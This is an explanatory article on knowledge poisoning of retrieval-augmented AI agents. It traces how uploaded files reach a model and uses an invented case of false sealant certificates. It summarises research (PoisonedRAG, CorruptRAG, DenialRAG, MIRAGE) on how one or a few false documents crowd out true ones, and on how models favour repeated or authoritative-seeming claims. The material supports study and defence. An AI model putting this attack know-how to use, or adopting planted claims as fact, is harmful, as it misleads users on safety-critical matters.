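# Flooding an AI agent's document store with false files, and whether agents can judge the credibility of what users upload

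## How an agent answers from a store of uploaded files

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that answers questions and takes actions for its users. Many agents work inside a single organisation and need facts that were not in the model's training data, such as price lists, test reports and safety rules. They usually get these facts through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model answers, a search system searches a collection of files for the pieces that most resemble the question and adds them to the model's input. The collection is the agent's document store, and any person or account that can add files to it is a contributor.

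RAG lets an agent answer from private and recent documents, but it also lets the people who contribute those documents influence the answers. If a contributor adds a file containing a false statement, the agent may later repeat that statement as fact. Flooding is the practice of adding many documents that support the same false claim.

In an invented example, a building firm's agent answers technical questions from site managers, and one manager asks whether a certain sealant is approved for drinking-water pipes. The correct answer is no, and it appears in two genuine documents in the store, one from a test laboratory and one from the safety office. The store also holds eighteen false files that list the sealant as approved, which one person uploaded through six accounts. The agent would reach its answer by the same steps as ordinary commercial and open-source products.

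### From upload to answer

Suppose an employee uploads the laboratory's report through the firm's internal website, which passes it to a hosted search service. OpenAI's *Files*, the developer reference for uploads, lists what such a service records: an identifier, the file's size, the upload time, the file name, the purpose of the upload and an optional expiry time. The record has no field for the person who uploaded the file. The firm's website may be able to identify the employee from their login, but that information is lost unless the website keeps its own log. The upload time also doesn't show how old a document is, since a ten-year-old certificate uploaded this morning gets this morning's timestamp.

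Software that a firm runs itself behaves much the same way. LlamaIndex, an open-source framework for connecting language models to documents, has a basic loader for files on a disk called *SimpleDirectoryReader*. By default, the loader attaches each file's path, name, type and size, and the dates it was created, last changed and last opened. Again, there is no field for the contributor, though a developer can write a function that adds one.

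The service then extracts the text. Llama Stack, an open-source toolkit for building applications on language models, does this automatically after detecting the file type. Extraction can lose a good deal. In OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, which documents an older tool that the company scheduled for shutdown in August 2026, images inside documents appear among the things the tool could not parse. For the laboratory's report that could include the letterhead, the stamp and a scanned signature, which a careful human reader would probably want to see. (A forger can imitate all of them, so their loss hurts less than one might think.)

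Next the service cuts the text into passages, pieces small enough to search and read separately. It measures them in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. OpenAI, in the guide to its current Retrieval API, gives a default of 800 tokens per passage, with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours, and Llama Stack has the same defaults. A report of N tokens, where N is at least 800, therefore yields

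number of passages = 1 + (N − 800) / 400, rounded up.

A one-page memo stays in one passage. A 4,000-token report becomes nine overlapping passages, so any sentence that isn't near the beginning or end appears in two of them.

Splitting a file into passages can separate its contents from information about who wrote them. The laboratory's name and the date of the test are probably on the title page, which goes into the first passage. The table with the result for drinking water may end up in the sixth, which includes neither. Because the system then selects passages for the model individually, one from the middle of a careful report can look as anonymous as one from a forgery.

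Developers can fix this by attaching labels to the file. OpenAI's *Files* reference for searchable stores lists, for each file, the time it was added to the store and up to sixteen optional attributes. Google's RAG service, File Search, has similar fields called "custom metadata", with an author and a year as the example. These optional fields stay empty unless the developer fills them, and they accept whatever the developer's program writes. An "author" label copied from the document's title page is therefore no more reliable than the title page itself.

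An embedding model then converts every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar lists. OpenAI's older tool used 256 numbers per passage. The service stores the lists alongside the text. Google deletes the raw file after 48 hours but keeps the indexed material until somebody removes it or Google retires the embedding model. A firm can therefore inspect a suspicious original months later only if it kept its own copy.

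All of this happens before anyone asks a question. When the site manager types her question, the model first determines whether to search, according to OpenAI's documentation for its current file search tool. The service may also rewrite the question as a shorter query. In one example from the Retrieval guide, a polite request for the height of the main office building becomes "primary office building height".

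Retrieval, the step that selects the passages the model will read, now begins. The service converts the query into an embedding q and compares it with the embedding p of each passage, commonly by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

The numerator is the dot product of the two lists, treated as vectors, and the denominator is the product of their magnitudes. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. OpenAI illustrates the measure with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 scores 65%, although it shares no words with the question. A sentence about eating a moon cake shares more words with the question than the other examples, but scores only 28%.

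This is a good measure of whether a passage is on the subject, but it does not measure whether the passage is true. A sentence that put the landing in July 1959 would presumably score about as well as one with the correct date, and a passage in which the sealant is approved can match the site manager's question as closely as one in which it is not. The formula also does not include who supplied the passage or when.

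Many services combine this comparison with a keyword search. The two methods each produce a ranked list, and reciprocal rank fusion merges them. In its usual weighted form a passage's score is

score(p) = w₁ / (c + rank₁(p)) + w₂ / (c + rank₂(p)),

where rank₁ and rank₂ are the passage's positions in the two lists, w₁ and w₂ are weights and c is a constant that softens the advantage of the very top places. OpenAI lets developers set the weights, so that a firm with many product codes in its files can give exact wording more influence. A reranking step may follow, in which another model reorders the best candidates by relevance.

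The service then keeps the k highest-scoring passages, a method called top-k search. OpenAI's Retrieval API returns up to ten by default and fifty at most. The older tool passed on up to twenty for most models, within a budget of 16,000 tokens, which is exactly twenty full-length passages. In the sealant case, suppose that each of the twenty files is short enough to form one passage and that nothing else in the store is relevant. By default, the API then returns ten of the twenty passages. Even if both genuine documents are among them, the other eight are false, and it may return neither genuine document.

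A developer can make a file's origin or date count at this stage. Both OpenAI and Google allow filters that restrict a search to files with certain labels, such as a date range or a named author, but these work only if the labels are present. In a forum thread titled *Attributes missing from vector store files when querying?*, one developer reported that labels present on every file were absent from some search results, and that filtered searches then missed those files. Nobody confirmed the fault described in that post, so it is weak evidence of a general problem. LlamaIndex provides a component that accounts for recency after the search, but the developer has to add it. Without such a step, a superseded safety notice can rank as high as its replacement.

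The selected passages go into the context, which is all the text the model can read when it answers. The labels can be lost again at this step. The search results in OpenAI's guide include an author for each file, such as the "Wildlife Department" and the "Transport Authority" in a made-up example about carrying woodchucks. But the sample code that passes those results to the model copies only the file identifier, file name and text. If a developer labelled every file and used this code unchanged, the model would not see the labels.

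LlamaIndex instead uses a template to add a file's labels to the passage text, and developers can hide chosen fields from the model. This is the better starting point for anyone who wants the model to consider sources, but the model still won't see a contributor's name if nobody recorded it.

The file name is the sign of a document's origin that most reliably reaches the model, and the contributor usually chooses it. The firm's logs may record the document's provenance, meaning where it came from, who added it and what was done to it, but the agent may not use that record when it answers.

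Finally, the model writes its reply. It can draw on both the passages and its prior knowledge (what it learned in training), but developers often steer it towards the passages. One version of OpenAI's sample code instructs the model to answer using only the provided sources. This is sensible when the documents are reliable, but it removes a possible check when they are false. The model adopts a claim when it presents the claim as its own conclusion, for example by telling the site manager that the sealant is approved, but not when it only notes that some files list an approval while the laboratory denies it.

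The site manager may see citations under the reply. Citations from OpenAI's file search tool identify the file by name, and Google's can include a page number. She can use them to open the document and check that it contains the claim, but they don't show who uploaded the file.

### What it means for an agent to learn from a file

People often say an agent has "learned" something from the files they gave it. They use the word for different processes, and a false claim ends up in a different place in each.

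In RAG, the model reads the files when it is asked a question, and the model itself does not change. If the firm deletes the eighteen false files, the agent loses access to them, though OpenAI says searches may still return the removed content for a short time. How many people a false file can affect depends on which store holds it. In OpenAI's older tool, a file attached to a conversation went into that conversation's own store, which by default expired seven days after its last use. The assistant could also have a store of its own, which every conversation with it searched. A false certificate there is available to anybody who asks, whereas one in a conversation's store misleads only one site manager.

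Some agents also save notes to a separate memory that they load or search in later sessions. After answering a question about the sealant, such an agent might note that the product is approved. The note can remain after every file it was based on has been deleted, and it may no longer list those files when the agent reads it later.

In further training, or fine-tuning, engineers use text, possibly from the store, to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Uploading a file for search does not do this by itself. OpenAI lists "fine-tune" as a purpose separate from "assistants", the label under which developers upload documents for its search tools. But this separation depends on how the firm uses its material, and a firm that later gathers documents or old answers for training can include a false claim in the training data.

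### Who adds files, and how false content gets in

Employees upload reports, minutes and manuals, often to a store that the whole firm searches. Customers add files when they attach invoices, photographs of damage or correspondence to a request. OpenAI mentions documents provided by users as material for its older tool. Outside partners, such as suppliers and subcontractors, may have accounts through which they deliver data sheets and certificates. The laboratory's report, or a forgery of it, might well have arrived through such an account.

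Automated feeds are easier to overlook. A program copies new files from a shared drive, a mailbox or a supplier's server into the store without anyone looking at them. LlamaIndex's loader can read from Amazon and Microsoft cloud storage, Google Drive and file-transfer servers. Anyone who can save a file to a connected folder can then add to the store, even without an account on the agent. The feed may add all of these people's files under a single service account, so they all appear as one contributor.

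The sealant case has the opposite problem. A good log would show six accounts behind the eighteen files, and an administrator could easily take them for six people. The technical limits of a hosted service wouldn't prevent the uploads either. OpenAI accepts up to 500 files in one batch and limits each store to 300 file-adding requests a minute. The rate cap protects the service from overload and applies to the whole store, so it doesn't restrict individual contributors.

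Much false content gets into stores by accident. Somebody uploads a draft, or an old data sheet stays in place after the manufacturer changes the formula. One of the sample filters in OpenAI's guide excludes files named "draft.txt" and "internal_notes.md", which suggests that the problem is familiar. Accidental errors usually don't support the same claim, whereas a person who floods a store makes every document support one claim and can write them with the expected question in mind. But accidental errors can also agree. If forty project folders each contain a copy of the same outdated data sheet, the search system finds forty files that agree, as it would after an attack.

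The difficulty also depends on the number of false documents. A single false certificate has to rank among the top passages, and the model may then read it alongside refusals from the laboratory and the safety office. Eighteen false certificates can fill most of the top places and make it seem that many sources agree.

False content differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands to the model in a document, for example to disregard other files or send data elsewhere. The eighteen sealant files state that a product has approval, as a genuine certificate would, and contain no commands, so a filter that looks for commands would pass all of them. Training a model to treat retrieved text as information and never as orders does not solve the problem either, because a model that followed this rule perfectly would still be working from false information.

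## How false documents crowd out true ones in search results

A false document has no effect until somebody asks a question on its subject. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that it must then meet. The retrieval condition is that the false passage is among the k passages the search system selects for the question. The generation condition is that the passage, once in the context, leads the model to the false answer.

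Meeting only one of these conditions achieves little. In one of the researchers' tests, the search system always selected copies of the question, because they matched it exactly, but the model gave the false answer only 3% of the time. Random-looking strings tuned to match the questions did no better. Plain false statements that the researchers had not adapted to the search system filled about half of the places in the search results there, and the model gave the false answer to 69% of the questions. In a second collection, plain statements filled 99% of the places, and the model gave the false answer to every question. Someone who knows nothing about search systems can therefore meet both conditions by writing clearly about the right subject. An outdated data sheet can also meet them, even if nobody meant it as an attack.

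### Five false passages among millions

Zou and colleagues used three public collections for testing question answering. Natural Questions and HotpotQA contain about 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages from Wikipedia, and MS MARCO contains 8.8 million passages from web pages. They chose 100 questions with short factual answers from each collection and used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question. They then added five false passages per question and had the system read the five passages that best matched each question. They assumed the attacker could neither read the document store nor query the model that would answer.

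The false answer appeared in the responses of Google's PaLM 2 to 97% of questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. Across the eight models tested, the lowest figure for an attacker with no access to the search system was 88%. The paper's summary reports a figure of 90% with five false texts per question in a store of millions of texts.

The number of false passages matched the number of passages the model read, which explains much of the result. On Natural Questions, 96% of the passages that reached the model were false, and on HotpotQA all of them were, so the model usually had nothing true to compare them with. The millions of other passages didn't protect it because they were about other things. When Zou and colleagues repeated the test on a Wikipedia collection of 21 million passages, the attack's success rate stayed between 94% and 100%.

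The attack's success rate rose with each false passage added, up to five, and then levelled off because the model was reading only five passages. When the model read more passages, the rate fell because the extra ones were genuine. But even with fifty passages in the context, about a tenth of them false, the false answer appeared for 41% of questions. Rewording the question before the search also helped only a little, lowering the success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%.

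These figures somewhat overstate how often the model adopted a false claim. The researchers counted the attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared in the reply, even if the reply mentioned it only to reject it. When they read the replies themselves, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. Even before the attack, the system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions sample correctly. An agent that could search repeatedly and reason between searches gave the false answer less often, in 72%, 58% and 52% of cases on the three collections.

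### The sealant case in numbers

A short calculation shows how quickly false passages can push out true ones. Suppose the store holds n false and m true passages about a question, all of them match it equally well, and nothing else in the store comes close. The search system then in effect draws k of the n + m passages at random. The average number of false passages among the k is

kn / (n + m),

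and the chance that the model reads no true passage at all is

C(n, k) / C(n + m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts all possible selections, and the numerator counts those made up entirely of false passages.

For the building firm, n is 18 and m is 2. If the model reads five passages, on average 4.5 are false. The chance that it sees neither genuine document is 8,568 / 15,504, or about 55%. With only three false files, the chance would be zero, because the model would read all five documents. The table gives other cases, including one where the model reads ten passages, the number OpenAI's Retrieval API returns by default.

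| False passages (n) | True passages (m) | Average number false among five | Chance of no true passage among five | Chance of no true passage among ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 2 | 4.5 | 55% | 24% |
| 98 | 2 | 4.9 | 90% | 81% |
| 18 | 4 | 4.1 | 33% | 7% |
| 18 | 10 | 3.2 | 9% | under 1% |

Going from three false files to eighteen raises the chance that all the true passages are excluded by 55 percentage points, while the next eighty files add only 35. Adding true passages lowers that chance considerably. If the firm had ten genuine passages on the sealant, eighteen false ones would exclude them all only 9% of the time, and a contributor would need about eighty false ones in total to bring the chance back to 55%.

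Retrieving more passages also makes it less likely that the search excludes every genuine document. At k = 20 the model would certainly receive both genuine documents, along with eighteen that contradict them. How that repetition affects the answer is a separate question from which documents the search returns.

True and false passages may not score equally, because a contributor can write false files to match the expected question more closely than a laboratory report does. If a question has two true passages and five false ones, equal scores would put an average of 3.6 false passages in the top five. Zou and colleagues measured 4.8 on Natural Questions. The comparison is rough because the number of true passages there varied by question, but it suggests that the formula underestimates how many false passages reach the top five. Splitting documents into passages can add to the problem when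 the laboratory's result sits in a table several pages after the product's name, since the passage containing the result may not include the name.

Some of the omitted factors help the genuine documents. These documents may contain the exact product code, which a keyword search ranks higher. A long report can also supply several passages on the same point, so m may be larger than the number of genuine files.

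The formula also assumes that passages are retrieved at random, but most searches return the same passages each time for the same words. Files with nearly the same wording get nearly the same score, so a batch of copies tends to rank together, either above or below a genuine document. The site manager may therefore get eighteen false passages ahead of the laboratory's report every time she asks, while a colleague who phrases the question differently gets the report first. The 55% is best read as an average over many questions and wordings.

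### When one document is enough

Later work found that one false passage per question can be enough. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that five false passages per question take a lot of effort to place and are easy to notice, so their attack, CorruptRAG, adds only one. They tested it on the same three collections with four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, each given five passages per question. The false answer appeared for 84% to 98% of questions, depending on the model, the collection and the version of the attack. The main PoisonedRAG method reached 52% to 83% when the researchers limited it to one false passage per question.

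CorruptRAG works by presenting the true answer as out of date rather than by displacing true passages, which can still fill four of the five places in the search results. A model that reads a correct passage beside this claim can mistake the passage for the old version.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared single-document attacks on eight newer models. The paper's own method names the true answer and says it is wrong. The comparison also covered PoisonedRAG limited to one passage, CorruptRAG, and AuthChain, which supports the false answer with invented experts or institutions. A fifth method inserts something closer to an instruction, so its results are less relevant to false content. The tests used only questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. The table averages the results over three collections.

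| Method, one document per question | Four smaller or cheaper models | Four frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| DenialRAG | 83.5% | 53.2% |
| CorruptRAG | 76.5% | 64.7% |
| AuthChain | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| PoisonedRAG | 54.7% | 42.8% |

Stronger models resisted every method better, but none of the average success rates fell below 40%. The ranking of the methods also changed. On GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, DenialRAG succeeded on 31% to 44% of questions and CorruptRAG on 69% to 91%. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a capable model can check a flat contradiction against its prior knowledge, but has more difficulty checking a claim that the facts have changed. If they are right, such claims would be hard to check in a firm's private store, because certificates, prices and product formulas do change and the model's training data usually contains none of them.

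The two groups disagree about how well CorruptRAG works. On GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues report success rates of 85% to 89% for the version both groups tested, while Zhurekbay and colleagues report 36% to 57%. Both used 100 questions from each collection and five passages per answer. The choice of questions may account for part of the gap, since dropping questions the system already got wrong removes the easiest targets. The gap makes any one of these percentages an unreliable forecast for a real store.

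All of these attacks also assume that the attacker knows the question. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. Its system adds one false document to the store, and the researchers then test the agent with questions that were not used to prepare the document. The stores are closer to what a firm might have, with about 40,000 biomedical texts, 2,100 financial reports and 3,100 documents about recent events. The documents are also much longer. Those in the events collection average 8,300 characters, compared with fewer than 500 in each of the three older collections. The researchers ran 1,000 trials for each collection, using GPT-4o mini to write the answers and another model to judge whether each answer was both wrong and consistent with the false document.

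When the false document targeted a single fact, it reached the top five in 76% of the biomedical trials and in nearly all of the others. The reported success rates were 78% for biomedicine, 96% for finance and 75% for events. These appear to be shares of the trials in which the search system found the false document, because the paper leaves the rate undefined wherever it never did. Multiplying the two steps for biomedicine gives

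0.757 × 0.783 ≈ 0.59,

so about 59% of all trials ended with the false answer. The same multiplication gives about 96% for finance and 75% for events.

A single document did much worse when it had to falsify many facts at once, and by the same calculation only 16% to 19% of those trials succeeded from start to finish. A false certificate about one sealant is therefore a more serious threat than a false handbook about the whole catalogue.

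Separating the two steps also shows why a larger context helps less than the reported rates suggest. As the number of passages rose from five to twenty in the biomedical trials, the attack's success rate fell from 78% to 63%, but the share of trials in which the false document reached the context rose from 76% to 95%.

| Passages read | False document reached the context | Success once it did | Success over all trials (product) |
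|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 60% |

The two changes cancel out. A false document is less likely to mislead the model when it appears alongside more documents, but the model encounters false documents more often.

Other results for single-document attacks also suggest that longer contexts give little protection. CorruptRAG's success rate barely changed between five and thirty passages. Zhurekbay and colleagues placed their false passage in the context every time and varied the number of genuine passages. The success rate stayed between 83% and 93% from one passage to twenty, although they tested this on only two small models. PoisonedRAG succeeded less often in longer contexts, so the protection seems to depend on what the false passage contains.

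Changing the search method made little difference either. When Chen and colleagues added a keyword search, the false document's share of appearances in the top five fell from 75.7% to 73.8%. In a separate test, they added a reranking step, and the share fell to 72.6%.

### Why thin coverage matters

The crowding formula suggests that having more true documents helps protect a store, and Chen and colleagues tested this. They kept one false document in the biomedical store and raised the number of correct documents on the same point from one to five, each worded differently. The attack's success rate fell at every step, from 78.3% to 63.0%. For false documents that targeted many facts, it fell from 46.8% to 37.6%. The false document also reached the top five less often, so the drop over all trials was larger than these figures show.

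A 63% success rate against five correct documents is still high. Adding true documents lowers the risk of crowding, but it doesn't reliably lead the model to the right answer once the false document is in its context. When the researchers kept the correct documents fixed and raised the number of false ones from one to five, the attack's success rate on single facts rose to 90.2%.

Zhang and colleagues tested a defence called correct knowledge expansion, a stronger version of giving the model more passages. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG passage from 69% to 14% according to the results table, though the paper's text gives 1%. CorruptRAG's success rate fell only from 97% to 80% in one version and from 95% to 81% in the other. Adding correct material thus seems to work much better against a bare false statement than against one that gives a reason to disregard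 the correct material.

Most questions have few true passages that help answer them, even before anyone adds false ones. Zhang and colleagues took 50 general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions, searched 2.7 million Wikipedia passages for each, and had GPT-4o mini judge which of the top five results were relevant. Most questions had fewer than three relevant passages, and none had five. A firm's document store will often hold even fewer on a particular sealant, supplier or machine part.

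True documents are likely to be scarcest where a subject is new or narrow, or where the true answer is negative. A manufacturer whose product passes a test has reason to circulate the certificate, which may end up in dozens of project folders, but nobody has much reason to circulate the news that a product has no approval. In the sealant case the correct answer is a refusal, so the firm may never get more than two documents that give it.

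In the extreme case, nothing true exists on the subject, as with a made-up product. Then m = 0, and the formula gives a probability of 1 that every passage is false, provided the store holds at least k false passages on the subject. If it holds fewer, passages about other subjects fill the remaining places. The model's prior knowledge is little help either, because a small supplier's latest real product would probably be missing from the training data too.

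By the same reasoning, a firm can take the easy precaution of writing a few plain documents on the questions where an error would be dangerous, in the words its staff use. This increases the number of true passages and makes them match staff searches more closely. The firm can only do this for questions it has anticipated.

### The open web and a private store

Many agents search the web as well as a private store, and the two differ in how hard it is to get a false document retrieved. Anybody can publish a web page, but a search engine has to find it and rank it against everything else on the subject, usually using signals such as links from other sites. An attacker can try to avoid having to get a new page ranked by altering one that already ranks well. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that malicious edits could reach 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

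Chen and colleagues also tested false articles on a live system. They built a website resembling a specialist news outlet and asked GPT-5 thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, about American sanctions and a plane crash in Pennsylvania. On the sanctions, the model cited the invented site beside established sources and repeated a false legal detail. On the crash, it identified a conflict between the site and Reuters and relied on the site, which cited nonexistent official bulletins. Because the researchers had put the page among the search candidates themselves, the test shows that the articles could mislead the model after retrieval, but not how often a real search would have found them. The test also covered only two cases.

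Adding a file to a private store requires an account or access to a connected folder, which most people don't have. But a contributor with that access faces much less competition, because the false file has to outrank only the firm's own documents on the subject. An employee or supplier may also know which questions people ask and how they word them, while an outsider has to guess.

When a web page is wrong, strangers can publish corrections that later searches can find, but only the firm's own contributors can correct its document store. Site managers who rely on the agent ask it because they don't know whether the sealant is approved, so they may be the last people to notice that the approval is false.

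## How language models weigh one source against another

After retrieval, the building firm's agent may have the laboratory's refusal in its context alongside several certificates that list the sealant as approved. A human reader would look at who wrote each document. Source weighting means giving a claim more or less influence depending on its stated source. Language models do this fairly consistently, even without instructions, but repetition influences them more, and they usually cannot confirm that the stated source is the real one.

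### A test with invented facts and sources

It is hard to measure how a model weighs sources using real documents, because its training data may already include the fact in question and will include a good deal about any well-known newspaper. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided both problems in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing the facts and the sources.

The researchers started with 373 fictional people, buildings, organisations and other entities, each described in a table. They then copied a table and changed one value, such as a date of birth, to something equally plausible. This gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. When the tables named no source, the models chose the altered value between 48.7% and 53.6% of the time, so they showed little bias toward either version.

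The invented sources were government agencies (for example, the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights"), local newspapers, social media accounts with random usernames, and private individuals with common American names. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The models ranged from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

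Each model read two conflicting tables and a question with two possible answers, A and B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, first without sources and then with a source named above each table. Their measure for a pair is

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named).

Suppose a model gives table A a probability of 50% when no sources are shown. If that rises to 62% when table A comes from a registry and table B from a social media account, the preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. "Preference" here means only this change in probability. Subtracting the original 50% removes any tendency to favour A for other reasons. Many models also favour whichever table comes first, or whichever comes second, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

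All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 ranked governments and newspapers above private individuals and social media accounts. The combined ranking put government first and newspapers second, and it stayed the same when the researchers changed the answer labels or reworded the instructions. In one variation, they stopped drawing attention to sources and left the heading of the unattributed table blank. Naming an institution still made almost every model favor a table, though less strongly, while naming an individual had mixed effects.

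The researchers also added circulation figures to the newspapers and follower counts to the social media accounts, and all the models tended to choose the more popular source. This preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so it was not just a preference for larger numbers. Academic titles, age, gender and whether a newspaper was local had only weak effects.

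However, an academic title is only weak evidence of expertise. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that language models shifted much more toward an answer when it was attributed to "human experts" than when the same answer was attributed to friends or other language models. The expert label increased the answer's influence whether it was right or wrong.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferences for real sources can also be strong, sometimes completely outweighing the content. These preferences changed with the model, the task and how the source appeared, so Schuster and colleagues' ranking is better read as a general tendency than as fixed weights.

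### Choosing an answer without enough evidence

Nothing in these conflicting tables shows which value is right, so a cautious model would decline to answer. Schuster and colleagues repeated the experiment with a third option, "Can't be answered". Without named sources, eight of the 13 models gave this option an average probability below 10%, and a ninth gave it 20%. The other four (three of the larger Qwen models and the largest Llama) gave it between about 30% and 59%. Naming the sources changed these probabilities only slightly for most models. Eleven of the 13 produced the same source ranking as before, so the preferences don't come only from the models being forced to choose.

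In a written reply, the agent could tell the site manager that the documents disagree. These multiple-choice experiments didn't test how often it would, but they suggest that many models will choose between two unsupported claims even when they have an explicit option not to.

A firm might try to find out how its agent weighs sources by asking it. The researchers also asked each model which of two sources was more credible, without showing it any conflicting facts. This gave 195 comparisons, from 15 contrasts between sources for each of the 13 models. In 139, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's behaviour and was significantly stronger. In 38, about one in five, the model's significant preference reversed when it was asked directly. For instance, two models had favoured facts from younger people over those from older people, but said older people were more credible.

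A language model's description of which sources it trusts does not reliably predict which ones its answers will follow. To find out how its agent treats supplier certificates, a firm would have to give the agent conflicting documents and change their stated sources.

### Repeating a claim can outweigh its source

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether repetition could outweigh the source ranking. They attributed one claim to a government agency, the highest-ranked kind of source, and the opposing claim to one or two social media accounts. In the first version, two accounts supplied identical tables. In the second, a single table named both accounts in its heading. In the third, one account's table appeared twice.

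For each version, they measured how far the source preference moved from its baseline, the value when each claim appeared once under one name. The table below shows the average change in percentage points by number of accounts and number of copies. The upper left entry is the baseline.

| Opposing claim | One account named | Two accounts named |
|---|---|---|
| Appears in one table | 0 | 6.17 |
| Appears in two tables | 30.04 | 33.90 |

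Two accounts that agree might provide a little more evidence than one, but a second copy of the same account's table adds none. Yet the models responded mainly to the number of tables rather than the number of accounts. Naming a second account above a single table had a small effect, and the models still preferred the government. Repeating one account's table had an effect almost five times as large and reversed the preference in every model. When there were already two tables, attributing the second to a different account added only about 4 points.

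Ordinary tests of whether models follow a majority usually add a new source and another copy of the claim at the same time, so their results don't show which one changed the answer. This comparison separates the two, and most of the change came from the repeated text. This is a repetition effect, meaning that a model accepts a claim more readily because the claim recurs, without new evidence.

Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side had a named source, so a named authority reduces the influence of repetition without overcoming it.

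If these results carry over to the sealant case, the model would respond to the contributor's eighteen files in much the same way if they came from one account instead of six. However, the experiment used only two identical copies, so it doesn't show what happens with more copies or reworded ones.

The results also warrant caution because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and answered without first writing out any reasoning. A current agent that compares documents step by step might notice that two are identical. The researchers also point out that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their tests, but that real collections rarely contain exact copies.

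### Changing the weights by instruction or training

A developer could tell the model not to count repetition as evidence. Schuster and colleagues added an instruction to identify the sources behind each answer, assess their credibility and disregard repetition. This moved the models back towards their original preferences, and it worked better against a single account repeated than against two different accounts. But in most cases it wasn't enough to restore the original ranking, with the exception of the largest Llama model.

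Fine-tuning did better, though the researchers tried it on only one small model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. They kept an unchanged copy of the model as a "teacher" and trained a second copy, the "student", to give the same answers when a claim appeared twice as the teacher gave when it appeared once. The quantity that training reduced was

loss = 0.2 × D(T₁ ‖ S₁) + 0.8 × D(T₁ ‖ S₂).

T₁ is the teacher's set of answer probabilities without repetition, S₁ is the student's without repetition, and S₂ is the student's with one table repeated. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term preserves the model's original behaviour, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when the table is repeated.

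The researchers trained the model on examples that used only newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it on government agencies and social media accounts. They also instructed the trained model to consider source credibility. The results below are averages over seven training runs, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Repetition effect before | Repetition effect after | Preference for government before | Preference for government after |
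|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

In the first row, the repetition effect fell by 79.2% while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. The model in the second row gave little weight to sources before training. It preferred the government over social media by only 3.4 points, and repeating the social media claim once moved its answers by nearly ten times as much.

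The method makes a model more consistent but doesn't make its preferences more accurate. It teaches the student to reproduce the teacher's response to a stated source, so a file that falsely names a government agency would keep most of its advantage, and its advantage over social media sources would grow.

### Uploaded files as documents and as users' claims

Government agencies and newspapers are easy to tell apart from social media accounts, but an uploaded file is both a document and something a user supplied. Two studies have tested which of these a model gives more weight, and they reached opposite conclusions.

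Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!* that models favour the user, which they call authority bias. They took passages from a reading test based on Wikipedia and made a second version of each, replacing the correct answer with another of the same kind, such as a different person's name. A language model then reworded one version, so the two differed only in style and in the answer. The researchers supplied one version as material from a database and put the other in the user's question.

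All six models tested made more mistakes when the user supplied the false version than when the database did. Error rates were 2.5% to 10.5% when the database was wrong and 11.6% to 32.8% when the user was wrong. The models, all now old, were ChatGPT-3.5, Gemma, Mistral, Vicuna and two sizes of Llama 2.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, found that models usually favoured what documents asserted over what users asserted. They tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and school mathematics. They placed a short assertion from a user, a document or both before each question. The simplest assertions stated that the user "assumed" a certain answer was correct or that documents "said" so.

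The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how much a correct assertion of each kind raised the odds of a correct answer. They then divided the user's effect by the document's:

ratio = (odds multiplier for a correct user assertion) / (odds multiplier for a correct document assertion).

A value below 1 means documents had more influence. Of the 54 combinations of a model and a set of questions, 39 fell below 1. The average was 0.895, and the values ranged from 0.43 to 1.55.

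The order of the sources may explain the disagreement. In the main experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues, the user's passage came after the database's, directly before the question. When they reversed the order, the gap between the two error rates, averaged over the six models, fell from 14.3 percentage points to 8.1. Vicuna's gap fell from 23.1 points to 1.5. The researchers conclude that order is not a significant factor, since every model still made more mistakes when the user was wrong. But order accounts for roughly two fifths of the average gap in their results. Li, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over both orders.

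The amount of text also matters. When Li, Li and colleagues replaced the bare assertions with full sentences about the question, identical for both sources apart from the attribution, the advantage of documents almost disappeared. The average ratio rose from 0.85 to 0.97 for common sense and from 0.84 to 0.99 for mathematics. In the 2025 experiment both sides supplied whole paragraphs, so the model may have had little preference for documents to overcome. The user also asked the model to read the supplied passage, which could have made the difference.

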